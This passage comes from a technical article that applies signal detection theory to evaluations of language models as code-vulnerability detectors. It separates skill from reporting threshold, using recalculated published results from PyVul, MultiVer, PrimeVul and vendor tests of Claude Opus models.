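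Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. The correct margins of error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### How many functions a comparison needs

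Comparing two models takes far more data than showing that one of them has some skill. Suppose one model has a d′ of 1.1 and another 1.4, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If each model judges its own sample, the number of vulnerable functions needed per model, with an equal number of safe ones, is roughly:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2V / (gap in d′)²

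The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. V is the variance of d′ multiplied by the number of items of each kind, which is 3.65 in the example above. With a gap of 0.3, N is 7.85 × 7.30 / 0.09 ≈ 640, so the evaluator would need 640 vulnerable and 640 safe functions for each model.

By the same formula, a test with 435 pairs, the size of the PrimeVul set in most papers, would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.36 or more. With 100 pairs, the gap would have to be about 0.76 or more. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many functions.

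Giving both models the same functions lowers these numbers, because a function that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for the other, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference between their d′ values. If the errors in the two d′ values have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls by half, to about 320 of each kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models on each question along with their standard errors. The software library in *evalci* (2026) estimates how many items are needed to compare accuracy and lets the user specify how strongly the models' results are linked.

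Running a model on the same functions again averages out the randomness in its answers, but only adding new functions reduces the error that comes from which functions were chosen. This limits what Gupta and Tanwisuth can conclude about the newest models, which they tested on only 28 to 30 requests because of cost. They repeated those requests under many different prompts, but if half of the requests were unsafe, a d′ of 1.09 would still have a margin of error of about ±1.

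### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on PyVul

Published scores often allow the same calculation even when a paper does not use signal detection theory. Quan and colleagues built a dataset called PyVul from flaws in Python packages, and tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 150 vulnerable and 150 safe functions. They published hit rates and precisions but no false-alarm rates. On a balanced set, precision P equals H/(H + F), and rearranging gives the missing rate:

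F = H × (1 − P) / P

For an unbalanced set, the evaluator multiplies the result by the ratio of vulnerable items to safe ones. The last three columns below are calculated from the published scores. The safe functions in this test were unrelated to the vulnerable ones.

| Model | Hit rate | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.3% | 65.8% | 0.443 | 17% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
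| GPT-3.5 | 61.1% | 50.8% | 0.555 | 59% | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 66.9% | 57.4% | 0.618 | 50% | 0.45 | −0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training | 81.3% | 63.9% | 0.716 | 46% | 0.99 | −0.39 |

GPT-4 caught about half as many flaws as GPT-3.5 and had the lowest F1 of any model. But GPT-3.5 flagged safe functions almost as often as vulnerable ones, so its extra hits came from flagging more functions overall. GPT-4 had the highest d′ of the three models without extra training.

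The evidence for GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is weak. The gap in d′ is 0.46 ± 0.43 if the errors are independent, so the interval barely excludes zero. The gap between GPT-4 and CodeQwen1.5 is far too small to rank them.

GPT-4's advantage also depended on the safe code being easy to distinguish from vulnerable code. When Quan and colleagues used repaired versions of the vulnerable functions as the safe code, GPT-4's hit rate was 32.7% and its precision 52.1%, which implies a false-alarm rate of 30% and a d′ of only 0.08. GPT-3.5's d′ on that test was −0.03. GPT-4 still had a much higher reporting threshold than GPT-3.5, but neither model could tell the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones.

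Recalculating scores can also reveal published errors. GPT-4's scores in the table correspond to 50 hits and 26 false alarms, or 174 correct answers out of 300 (58.0%). The paper reports GPT-4's accuracy as 51.3% on this test and 58.0% on the repaired versions. But the counts for the repaired versions, 49 hits and 45 false alarms, give 51.3%, so the two figures are evidently swapped.

### MultiVer's high hit rate

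A system called MultiVer (Rajan, 2026) later seemed to beat the best hit rate in that table. It gave each function to four agents, which looked respectively for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow code and poor style. The agents used pattern matching and, where that was not enough, Claude Opus 4.5. In the main setting, MultiVer flagged a function if the security agent or the correctness agent raised a warning. It caught 82.7% of the vulnerable functions, and the paper presented it as the first system without extra training to surpass the specially trained GPT-3.5, which caught 81.3%.

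The paper also gave false-alarm rates for three settings, measured on 100 vulnerable Python functions and 102 repaired ones. The d′ and c values below are calculated from these rates.

| MultiVer setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent's warning is enough | 82.7% | 85.0% | −0.09 | −0.99 |
| Same, without looking up similar examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | −0.16 | −1.48 |
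| Weighted vote of all four agents | 37.7% | 35.3% | 0.06 | 0.35 |

All three values of d′ are close to zero, well within their margins of error of ±0.35 to ±0.53. The settings differ greatly in threshold, and the hit rate rises from 38% to 92% as the threshold falls. Changing the voting rule affected how readily MultiVer reported flaws but had no measurable effect on its ability to recognise them.

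The voting rule is enough to explain the high hit rate. If two agents each flag half of all functions at random, and a function counts as flagged when either agent flags it, they flag 75% of the vulnerable functions and 75% of the safe ones. Rajan credited the team of agents with adding 17 percentage points to the security agent's hit rate of 65.7%. The paper gave no false-alarm rate for the security agent alone, so that gain may have come entirely from a lower threshold.

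Rajan defended the many false alarms by arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only wastes an engineer's time. This is a good reason to give a skilled system a low threshold, but not to use a system with no skill, because a program that flags every function has a hit rate of 100% and costs almost nothing to run. That program's F1 on these 202 functions would be 0.662, against MultiVer's 0.614, and its lead would be larger on F-scores weighted towards recall.

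The paper's error analysis points to the same weakness. MultiVer wrongly flagged 86 of the 102 repaired functions, which Rajan attributes mainly to the language model's inability to tell vulnerable code from a nearly identical repaired version. For example, two functions that handle web addresses may differ by a single validation call, and the model flags both because both contain the risky operation.

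Even the claim that MultiVer beat GPT-3.5 was weaker than it looked. The paper gave the hit rate as 82.7% ± 0.6%, where 0.6 is the spread between three runs on the same functions. The margin of error from testing only 100 vulnerable functions is about ±7.4 percentage points, several times the 1.4-point lead. Comparing d′ is no fairer, because the trained GPT-3.5's d′ of 0.99 is based on unrelated safe functions, while MultiVer's is based on repaired ones.

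### What one pair of rates can prove

MultiVer's three settings make it easy to tell skill from threshold, but most publications give only one operating point (a hit rate and a false-alarm rate) for each model. Two models' points can reveal a difference in skill, depending on where they lie.

If one model has more hits and no more false alarms than another, it separates vulnerable from safe code better at that level of strictness, whatever the shape of the curves. In the earlier example, Model C had 60 hits and 10 false alarms, and Model B had 50 and 14. Model B could gain hits by lowering its threshold, but its false alarms would rise further above C's. The difference between the models could still be due to chance. With 100 vulnerable functions per model and independent errors, the ten-point difference in hit rate has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

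When a model reports fewer bugs than its predecessor, it usually has both fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and these counts alone don't show which model is more skilled. Model A had 80 hits and 40 false alarms, while Model B had 50 and 14. If the bell curves for vulnerable and safe code are equally wide, A would keep 51 hits if it became as strict as B, which would make the models equally skilled. But Cacioli measured unequal widths on trivia questions, which suggests that the vulnerable curve might be wider than the safe one. If it is, A could keep about 63 hits and would be the more skilled model. Equal d′ values are therefore weak evidence of equal skill when the models' thresholds are very different.

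If a new model has fewer hits and fewer false alarms than Model A, and its precision is also lower on the same test, the evaluator can say that the change was for the worse without assuming a curve. For example, discarding half of Model A's reports at random would leave about 40 hits and 20 false alarms. A new model with 30 hits and 20 false alarms does worse than that.

Higher precision is much less informative, since a stricter threshold alone explains Model B's lead over Model A. Under the two-curve model, Model A could match the 86% precision of the more skilled Model C by raising its threshold until it caught about 28 flaws with four or five false alarms, but Model C catches 60 flaws at that precision. Higher precision is good evidence of skill only if the hit rate hasn't fallen, since lowering a threshold to catch more flaws ordinarily reduces precision.

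### Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

Many papers replace the two rates with one overall score, which usually mixes skill and threshold again. The table below applies three common scores to the earlier models, each tested on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions. It also includes a program that flags everything and a version of Model A with a very high threshold, whose results are calculated from the two-curve model.

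| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | 70% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Model A, very strict | 11 | 1 | 1.09 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 50 | 14 | 1.08 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Model C | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 55% when Model A becomes very strict, although its skill stays the same. On a balanced set, accuracy is highest when the threshold lies midway between the curves, so reporting too readily or too reluctantly lowers it. On an unbalanced set, a program that reports nothing can have higher accuracy than a model with some skill. If only 5 of every 100 functions are vulnerable, a program that reports nothing is right 95% of the time, while Model A is right 61% of the time.

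Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model errs by flagging too many functions or too few. Quan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 300 functions from vulnerable and repaired pairs, after which its accuracy was 50.0%. Their table gives a hit rate of 0%, which means the model flagged nothing, but they write that it flagged every function. An accuracy of 50.0% is consistent with both. After training on 1,500 such functions, the model flagged almost everything, with a hit rate of 99.3%, and its accuracy was again 50.0%.

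The two failures get very different F1 scores. The paper reports an F1 of 0 for the first model and 0.665 for the second, although neither had any skill. The second score is higher than GPT-4's 0.443 on the easier test. In the table above, Model A also has a higher F1 than Model C because it flags more, although Model C is clearly more skilled.

This preference for flagging follows from the formula. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a program with no information about the items gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. Suppose that a items out of n are vulnerable and the program flags k items at random. It can expect k × a/n hits. Because F1 equals twice the hits divided by the number of vulnerable items plus the number flagged, the expected score is:

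expected F1 = 2k(a/n) / (a + k)

Each additional flag increases the numerator by a larger percentage than the denominator, so the score rises until k equals n, where it reaches 0.667 on a balanced set.

Lipton and colleagues also worked out how a model that can give each item an accurate probability of being vulnerable should maximise F1. It should flag every item whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can reach. If that F1 is 0.60, it should flag anything with at least a 30% chance of being vulnerable. F1 is at most 1, so the cutoff never exceeds 50%. A team that wants reports only of flaws that are at least 90% likely would therefore choose the wrong model or prompt if it selected by F1.

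Matthews correlation is a better guide to whether a model has any skill at all. It is the ordinary correlation between the model's verdicts and the truth, with each flag and each vulnerable item counted as 1 and everything else as 0. In terms of the four counts it is:

(hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) / √(flagged × passed × vulnerable × safe)

The Matthews correlation has an expected value of zero for random guessing at any threshold. If a program flags everything, the formula gives 0/0, which evaluators conventionally score as zero. MultiVer's main setting has an F1 of 0.614, which looks respectable, but its published rates give a Matthews correlation of −0.03.

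When Matthews correlation is above zero, however, it also depends on the threshold. It falls from 0.41 to 0.21 when Model A becomes very strict, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the model had lost half its skill. It also depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable. If that share were 5% instead of 50%, Model A's Matthews correlation would drop from 0.41 to 0.18 even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

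## Tracing the full trade-off curve

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a model at a single threshold. If the model also scores how suspicious each function looks, the evaluator can calculate both rates at many thresholds from the same answers. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

A stricter threshold moves a model down and to the left along its curve, while greater skill moves the whole curve towards the top left corner. When a new model reports fewer bugs than its predecessor, the evaluator can check whether it has only moved along its predecessor's curve or lies above or below it.

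### Building a curve from grades

Suppose Model A from the earlier example grades each of its 200 functions from 1 (almost certainly safe) to 5 (almost certainly vulnerable). The evaluator first counts only functions graded 5 as flagged, then those graded 4 or 5, and so on down the scale.

| Lowest grade treated as flagged | Vulnerable functions with this grade | Safe functions with this grade | Total hits | Total false alarms | d′ | c |
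|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 51 | 14 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 29 | 26 | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 95 | 70 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 100 | 100 | – | – |

A cutoff at grade 3 gives Model A's original 80 hits and 40 false alarms, and a cutoff at grade 4 nearly matches Model B's 50 and 14. Five grades give four useful operating points, because a cutoff at the lowest grade flags everything. The threshold c changes greatly from row to row while d′ hardly changes, as the two-curve model predicts when the curves are equally wide. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*, a study of a listening test, applies the same check to participants' confidence ratings.

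The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises all the operating points in one number. The evaluator joins neighbouring points with straight lines, starting at 0% on both axes and ending at 100%, and adds up the strips beneath them:

AUC = ½ Σ (Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

For Model A, the five strips are 0.0052, 0.0385, 0.1703, 0.2625 and 0.2925, which add up to an AUC of 0.769. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function has a higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. The 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions form 10,000 pairs. The vulnerable function has the higher grade in 6,836 of them and the same grade in 1,708, which gives (6,836 + 1,708/2) / 10,000 = 0.769. An AUC of 0.5 means the grades carry no information, and an AUC of 1 means every vulnerable function has a higher grade than every safe one.

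A coarse scale lowers the AUC because the straight lines between operating points run below the smooth curve, which bulges upwards. A smooth curve for Model A would have an AUC of 0.78. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one operating point, and the formula becomes (1 + H − F)/2. That gives 0.70 if Model A flags grades 3 and above, but 0.61 if it flags only grade 5, so an "AUC" calculated from yes-or-no verdicts still depends on the threshold.

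*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of thousands of memory experiments that compared two conditions with equal skill but different thresholds. In many scenarios, the straight-line AUC falsely showed a difference in skill more often than it should have, because the area missed by the straight lines depends on where the points lie. Evaluators should use as many grades as the model can meaningfully distinguish, and the same scale for every model.

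### Getting grades from a language model

The method that needs the fewest runs, one per function, is to ask the model for a number with each verdict, such as a probability from 0 to 100 that the function is vulnerable. The model has to give a number for every function, including those it wouldn't flag. If it states its confidence only in the bugs it reports, the evaluator can trace the curve towards stricter thresholds but can't learn what the model would have found at a more lenient one.

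Stated confidence is often coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of answers on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), Mistral-Medium-2508 essentially used only two points of a five-point confidence scale in one task. Asking for a number may also change how a model reasons about the code. The evaluator can check for this by also running the ordinary yes-or-no test. If that test's operating point lies clearly off the curve from the confidence ratings, asking for ratings has changed the model's skill.

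Verdict probabilities give finer grades. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. If the answer must begin with "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the grade without an additional run. But not every provider makes these probabilities available, and a model that has to answer immediately can't reason first, which may lower its skill. If it does reason first, the reasoning has often settled the verdict by the time it answers, and most of the probabilities will be close to 0 or 1.

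The evaluator should use the probability of the verdict word rather than the average probability of a whole written report. Cacioli found that the average is misleading because it partly measures fluency. Even when wrong, the trivia answers that small models wrote had average probabilities about as high as those of correct answers from the answer key.

A third source of grades is the share of repeated runs that flag a function. Nine runs give ten possible grades, from 0 of 9 to 9 of 9, at nine times the cost of one run. One call to Claude Opus 4.5 in Rajan's MultiVer system cost about $0.13. At that price, nine runs on both functions in each of PrimeVul's 435 pairs would cost about $1,000.

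Repeating runs can also raise skill, because it averages out random errors. Suppose a model flags each vulnerable function 60% of the time and each safe one 40% of the time, independently from run to run. Its single-run d′ is 0.51. If the evaluator flags functions that at least five of nine runs flagged, the hit rate rises to 73%, the false-alarm rate falls to 27%, and d′ rises to 1.25. A curve built from the nine-run counts describes the nine-run procedure, so a user who runs the model once will not get the same skill. If the model gives the same answer every time, the additional runs add no grades.

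Votes among agents work similarly, but the agents differ in their instructions and often in their skill. An agent that looks for slow code may add little except noise, while a second security agent may catch flaws the first one missed. Rajan's weighted vote already produces a grade by multiplying each agent's severity rating (0, 0.5 or 1) by the agent's confidence and a fixed weight, then adding up the results. An evaluator could trace a curve by varying the cutoff on that sum, without any further model calls.

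The last method uses a series of increasingly strict prompts, from "report anything suspicious" to "report only flaws you are certain of". With five prompts, the model runs five times on each function. Each prompt gives an operating point that a user could choose, which makes this the most realistic of these methods. But a prompt can also change what the model looks for, in which case the points don't belong to one curve.

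In Cacioli's test with two small models, a conservative prompt changed the threshold, c, by only 0.01 to 0.11 while lowering measured skill by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the models refuse 8–11% of questions. In Servajean and Servajean's test with newer models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all moved their thresholds in the expected direction when a prompt described one of two possible answers as high-risk.

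### Cacioli's temperature experiment

Temperature looks like a convenient way to trace a curve, since an evaluator can change it without rewriting the prompt. It also resembles a threshold mathematically, because it changes how a model turns its internal scores into word probabilities but leaves the scores for any given text unchanged. Cacioli tested whether temperature acts as a pure threshold, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

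The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, making 168,000 trials in total. Correct answers counted as "signal" and wrong answers as "noise". For the evidence, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer and divided these averages into 20 grades.

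If temperature only moved the threshold, c would change steadily while AUC stayed within 0.016 of its starting value. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets.

| Model | AUC at temperature 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
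| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The threshold moved, but AUC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 across the models and question sets, far beyond the limit. The models had not become more knowledgeable. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to higher temperatures spreading out the evidence, which separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Raising the temperature also changes the answers themselves, whereas a person in a hearing test hears the same sound however cautious they are.

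A test on code avoids part of this problem because the function and its label stay the same at every temperature. But the reasoning a model writes before its verdict still changes, so temperature could affect skill. Evaluators should hold temperature fixed and get their grades another way.

Cacioli's later paper, revised in July 2026, weakens the result somewhat. Cacioli added a fourth model and corrected the automatic scoring, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. He also used a different measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the model's confidence removes. For three of the four models, this share stayed nearly constant as temperature rose. The change in measured skill therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

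### When the curves have different widths

In the March experiment, Cacioli also found that evidence for correct answers varied more than evidence for wrong ones, by plotting z(H) against z(F). If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves, the operating points fall on a straight line. Its slope s is the width of the noise curve (wrong answers) divided by the width of the signal curve (correct answers). Equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli's slopes were between 0.52 and 0.87, and in human memory tests the slope is typically about 0.8.

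Unequal widths make d′ depend on the threshold. Suppose the safe curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the vulnerable curve has its centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t, z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Substituting the first into the second and subtracting z(F) gives:

d′ = μ/σ + (1/σ − 1) × z(F)

The second term disappears only if σ is 1. Otherwise d′ changes with the false-alarm rate even though the curves don't move. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example in which μ and σ are both 1.5. The rates below are calculated from those values.

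| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (t = 1) | 63% | 16% | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Middle (t = 0) | 84% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Lenient (t = −1) | 95% | 84% | 0.67 | 1.18 |

An evaluator who compared the strict and lenient rows by d′ would conclude that the strict model was twice as skilled, although both rows come from the same pair of curves. Whenever the vulnerable curve is the wider one, this error favours a model that reports fewer bugs.

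The last column, d_a, corrects for this. It is the distance between the centres of the curves divided by the root-mean-square of their standard deviations (the square root of the average of their squares). In terms of the two rates and the slope it is:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In the strict row, z(H) is 0.33, z(F) is −1 and s is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The bracket is therefore 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.00 and the factor in front is 1.18, so d_a is 1.18. When s is 1, d_a equals d′.

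The error is large in human data. Miyoshi and colleagues analysed results from 1,152 people in 11 visual detection datasets. The average d′ was 1.85, while the average d_a was 1.36 with widths estimated from response times and 1.43 with widths estimated from confidence ratings. d′ was most inflated for the people with the strictest thresholds.

A larger test does not correct a measure that assumes the wrong curve shape. Levi and colleagues describe earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues in which such a measure was applied to two equally skilled groups. As the data grew, it showed a false difference more and more often, eventually every time. In Levi and colleagues' own simulations, d_a largely avoided such errors. But d_a still assumes bell curves, and it needs at least two operating points to estimate the slope, preferably four or more.

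With only one operating point, the evaluator can at least compute d_a with several plausible slopes. Models A and B have almost the same d′, but their d_a values are 1.15 and 0.95 if both have a slope of 0.8, and 1.20 and 0.81 if both have a slope of 0.63, the value Cacioli measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Using a slope measured on trivia questions is risky, however. Llama-3-8B-Base had a slope of 0.78 in March but 1.18 in Cacioli's later paper, where slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. The corrected scoring explains little of this change, since the model's slope in the later paper was also 1.18 with the old scoring. A more likely cause is that the later paper divided the evidence into eight groups of equal size instead of 20 grades of equal width. An evaluator should therefore measure the slope on the same code as the rest of the test, and check whether it changes when the grades are grouped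 differently.

### Comparing models whose curves cross

If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first model is more skilled at every threshold. But curves with different slopes can cross, and then which model is better depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. In the following hypothetical example, Model D has equal widths and a d′ of 1.3, while Model E has the curves from Miyoshi and colleagues' example.

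| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hit rate at 0.5% false alarms | 10% | 24% |
| Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 37% | 46% |
| Hit rate at 20% false alarms | 68% | 67% |
| Hit rate at 40% false alarms | 85% | 80% |
| Average hit rate from 0% to 10% false alarms | 34% | 44% |

Model D has the higher AUC, but Model E catches more flaws at any false-alarm rate below about 18%. A maintainer who can read only a few reports should choose E. AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including those at which a model flags most of the safe code, and few teams would use a model that way.

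The simplest remedy is to compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. This works even when only one model supplies grades. For example, Model C has only one operating point, at 60 hits and 10 false alarms. A straight line between Model A's two strictest points gives A about 41 hits at 10 false alarms, so C lies well above A's curve.

The last row of the table shows the partial AUC, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate, as the table does, gives an average hit rate. This average varies less by chance than the hit rate at a single point because it uses more of the curve. Evaluators should choose the false-alarm limit before they see the results, because a different limit can reverse the ranking when the curves cross.

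PrimeVul's score of this kind is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its false-alarm rate is capped at 0.5%, so lower is better. The five models from 2024 or earlier that Ding and colleagues trained and tested on PrimeVul missed 89–92%. A model with no skill would miss 99.5%.

The score can rank models differently from F1. On BigVul, an older dataset with many wrong labels, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of the five models, 0.68, and missed 69% of vulnerable functions at the 0.5% limit. UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.65 but missed only 62%.

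Ding and colleagues also tried to improve UniXcoder by penalising it more heavily for missed vulnerabilities during training. In one setting, this raised its F1 on PrimeVul from 0.21 to 0.24. The share of pairs in which it flagged both versions rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%, depending on the penalty, but it still missed about 90% of vulnerabilities at the 0.5% limit. The penalty mostly made the model more likely to flag code, which was enough to raise its F1.

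A false-alarm limit of 0.5% requires a very large set of safe code. PrimeVul's full test set has 25,216 safe functions, so the limit allows 126 false alarms. The paired set that Fang and colleagues used has only 435, so the limit allows two, and the hit rate depends almost entirely on the three safe functions that happened to look most dangerous. A limit of 5% or 10% would allow 21 or 43 false alarms on the paired set and give a much steadier comparison.

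### Asking which of two versions is vulnerable

An evaluator can also remove the reporting threshold from the test by using a forced choice, in which the model sees the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code side by side and has to say which one is vulnerable. Because the model can't decline to answer, a cautious model doesn't lose points for staying silent.

The accuracy of a forced choice follows from the two-curve model. The model picks the version with the stronger evidence, so it is right whenever the vulnerable version's evidence minus the safe version's is above zero. This difference has an average of d′. Its variance is 2, because each version contributes a variance of 1. So:

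accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. The formula gives 50% for a d′ of 0, 76% for a d′ of 1, and 92% for a d′ of 2. When the two bell curves have unequal widths, the same formula holds with d_a in place of d′, and the result equals the AUC of a smooth curve.

The formula assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful for two versions of one function. If the function looks dangerous overall, both versions look dangerous, and comparing them cancels out what they share. If the two pieces of evidence have a correlation of r, accuracy rises to Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))). A model with a d′ of 1 would then choose correctly 94% of the time at a correlation of 0.8. High forced-choice accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model could recognise the flaw without seeing the repaired version, which is usually unavailable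 in real use.

The order of the versions also matters. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes how a preference for one position raises accuracy when the right answer is in that position and lowers it otherwise. The evaluator should show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of trials but makes the preference measurable. Suppose a model answers "A" in 98% of cases when A is vulnerable and in 80% of cases when B is. Its overall accuracy is 59%, which the formula converts to a d′ of 0.32. Treating "A" as the report and correcting for the preference gives [z(0.98) − z(0.80)]/√2, or 0.86.

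Very easy choices don't allow a precise estimate of d′. In Cacioli's four-option trivia test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 97.5% of the time, which is too close to 100%. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options plausible enough to bring accuracy down to 70–85%.

In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 pairs of C and C++ functions and 500 pairs of Java functions in random order. When asked for the more secure version, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 87% of the C and C++ pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 88% and Kimi K2.5 in 89%. When asked only which version they preferred, with no mention of security, the 14 models' average score fell by just two percentage points. Damie and colleagues interpret this as a preference for secure code. It could also be a preference for longer code, since repairs usually add a check. The paper gives no score for a rule that always picks the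 longer version.

Such a rule can score very well without using any information about what the code does. Suppose the vulnerable version is the shorter one in 80 of 100 pairs, a somewhat smaller share than in Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection. By the formula above, always picking the shorter version as vulnerable then gives a d′ of 1.19, which is higher than Model A's.

The length rule works on 80 of these pairs, so a model that is right on 95 must be right on at least 15 of the other 20, which length alone can't explain. A model that is right on 85 may be right on only 5 of those 20, which is worse than guessing, as a model that relied mostly on length would be.

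Pairs can contain cues other than length, so even a score that length can't explain doesn't prove that a model understood the flaws. Rajan mentions functions with names like get_url and get_safe_url, which alone suggest the answer. Evaluators should publish the score of the best simple rule next to the models' scores, and report accuracy separately for the pairs that rule gets wrong. They can also give functions neutral names and add harmless checks to the vulnerable versions until both versions are the same length.

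## Testing whether a prompt changed skill or threshold

Review prompts often contain instructions such as "be conservative", "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 may follow these more faithfully than earlier models did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but not report those it judges to be below the stated bar. Precision then usually rises, and the measured hit rate can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs.

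Anthropic recommends asking the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and a severity for each, and filtering the list in a later step. If the model has to do its own filtering, Anthropic recommends giving it a concrete threshold, such as reporting any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failing test or a misleading result, and omitting only matters of style. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning for a later model. Neither guide gives figures, and a fall in the hit rate could also mean that a model has become worse at finding bugs.

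### CodeRabbit's tests of two Opus models

*Opus 4.8 benchmark results for AI code review and code generation* describes a test by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. CodeRabbit ran Opus 4.8 on 100 open-source pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and compared it with the mix of models its product was using at the time. Critical findings fell from 35 to 29, and major ones from 119 to 81. CodeRabbit's "working explanation" is that Opus 4.8 takes conservative instructions literally. This is a conjecture, because CodeRabbit published no run with a looser prompt. The comparison also doesn't show what changed from one Opus model to the next, because the baseline was a mix of models.

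The explanation also doesn't fit well with the rough doubling of both minor findings and nitpicks, because a model that obeyed "only report high-severity issues" should have reported fewer of them. Opus 4.8 may have found many of the same bugs and rated them as less severe, which would change the labels but not skill or threshold. The fall in critical findings may also be due to chance. If the two counts vary independently, the gap of 6 has a margin of error of about ±16. The gap of 38 in major findings is less likely to be due to chance, because its margin is about ±28.

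In the same test, CodeRabbit gave Opus 4.8 less time to reason. The model then raised what a senior reviewer would have raised on five fewer of the 100 pull requests, and its precision fell by four percentage points. A fall in both measures suggests lower skill, although a difference of five pull requests could be chance.

CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) used about 100 known issues and three runs per setup. At its second-highest effort level, x-high, Opus 5 caught 55.2% of the issues, against 61.1% for the production mix. Its main comments were more precise, at 39.3% against 35.2%. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, but so would several combinations of changes in threshold and skill. When CodeRabbit also counted low-confidence comments, Opus 5 was less precise than the production mix, at 28.6% against 32.8%. CodeRabbit advises teams to compare restrictive prompts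 with broad reporting followed by filtering, but it published no such comparison itself.

A change that raises both the hit rate and precision is easier to interpret. OpenAI found that its code reviewer improved on both when it could search the whole repository and run the code, which points to greater skill. OpenAI then chose a product setting that favours precision, which is a decision about the threshold.

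### Crossing two models with three prompts

An evaluator can separate these explanations by giving the old and the new model the same vulnerable and safe functions under three prompts. In the strict prompt, the evaluator asks only for flaws the model is certain of. In the neutral prompt, they ask whether the code is vulnerable, and in the report-everything prompt, they ask for anything suspicious. They keep tools, budgets and temperature the same and start a fresh session for each function. Cacioli found that changing the temperature also changes measured skill, so it can't replace the prompts. Each level of strictness should have two or three wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

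The table gives hypothetical results for 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions.

| Prompt | Model | Hits | False alarms | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
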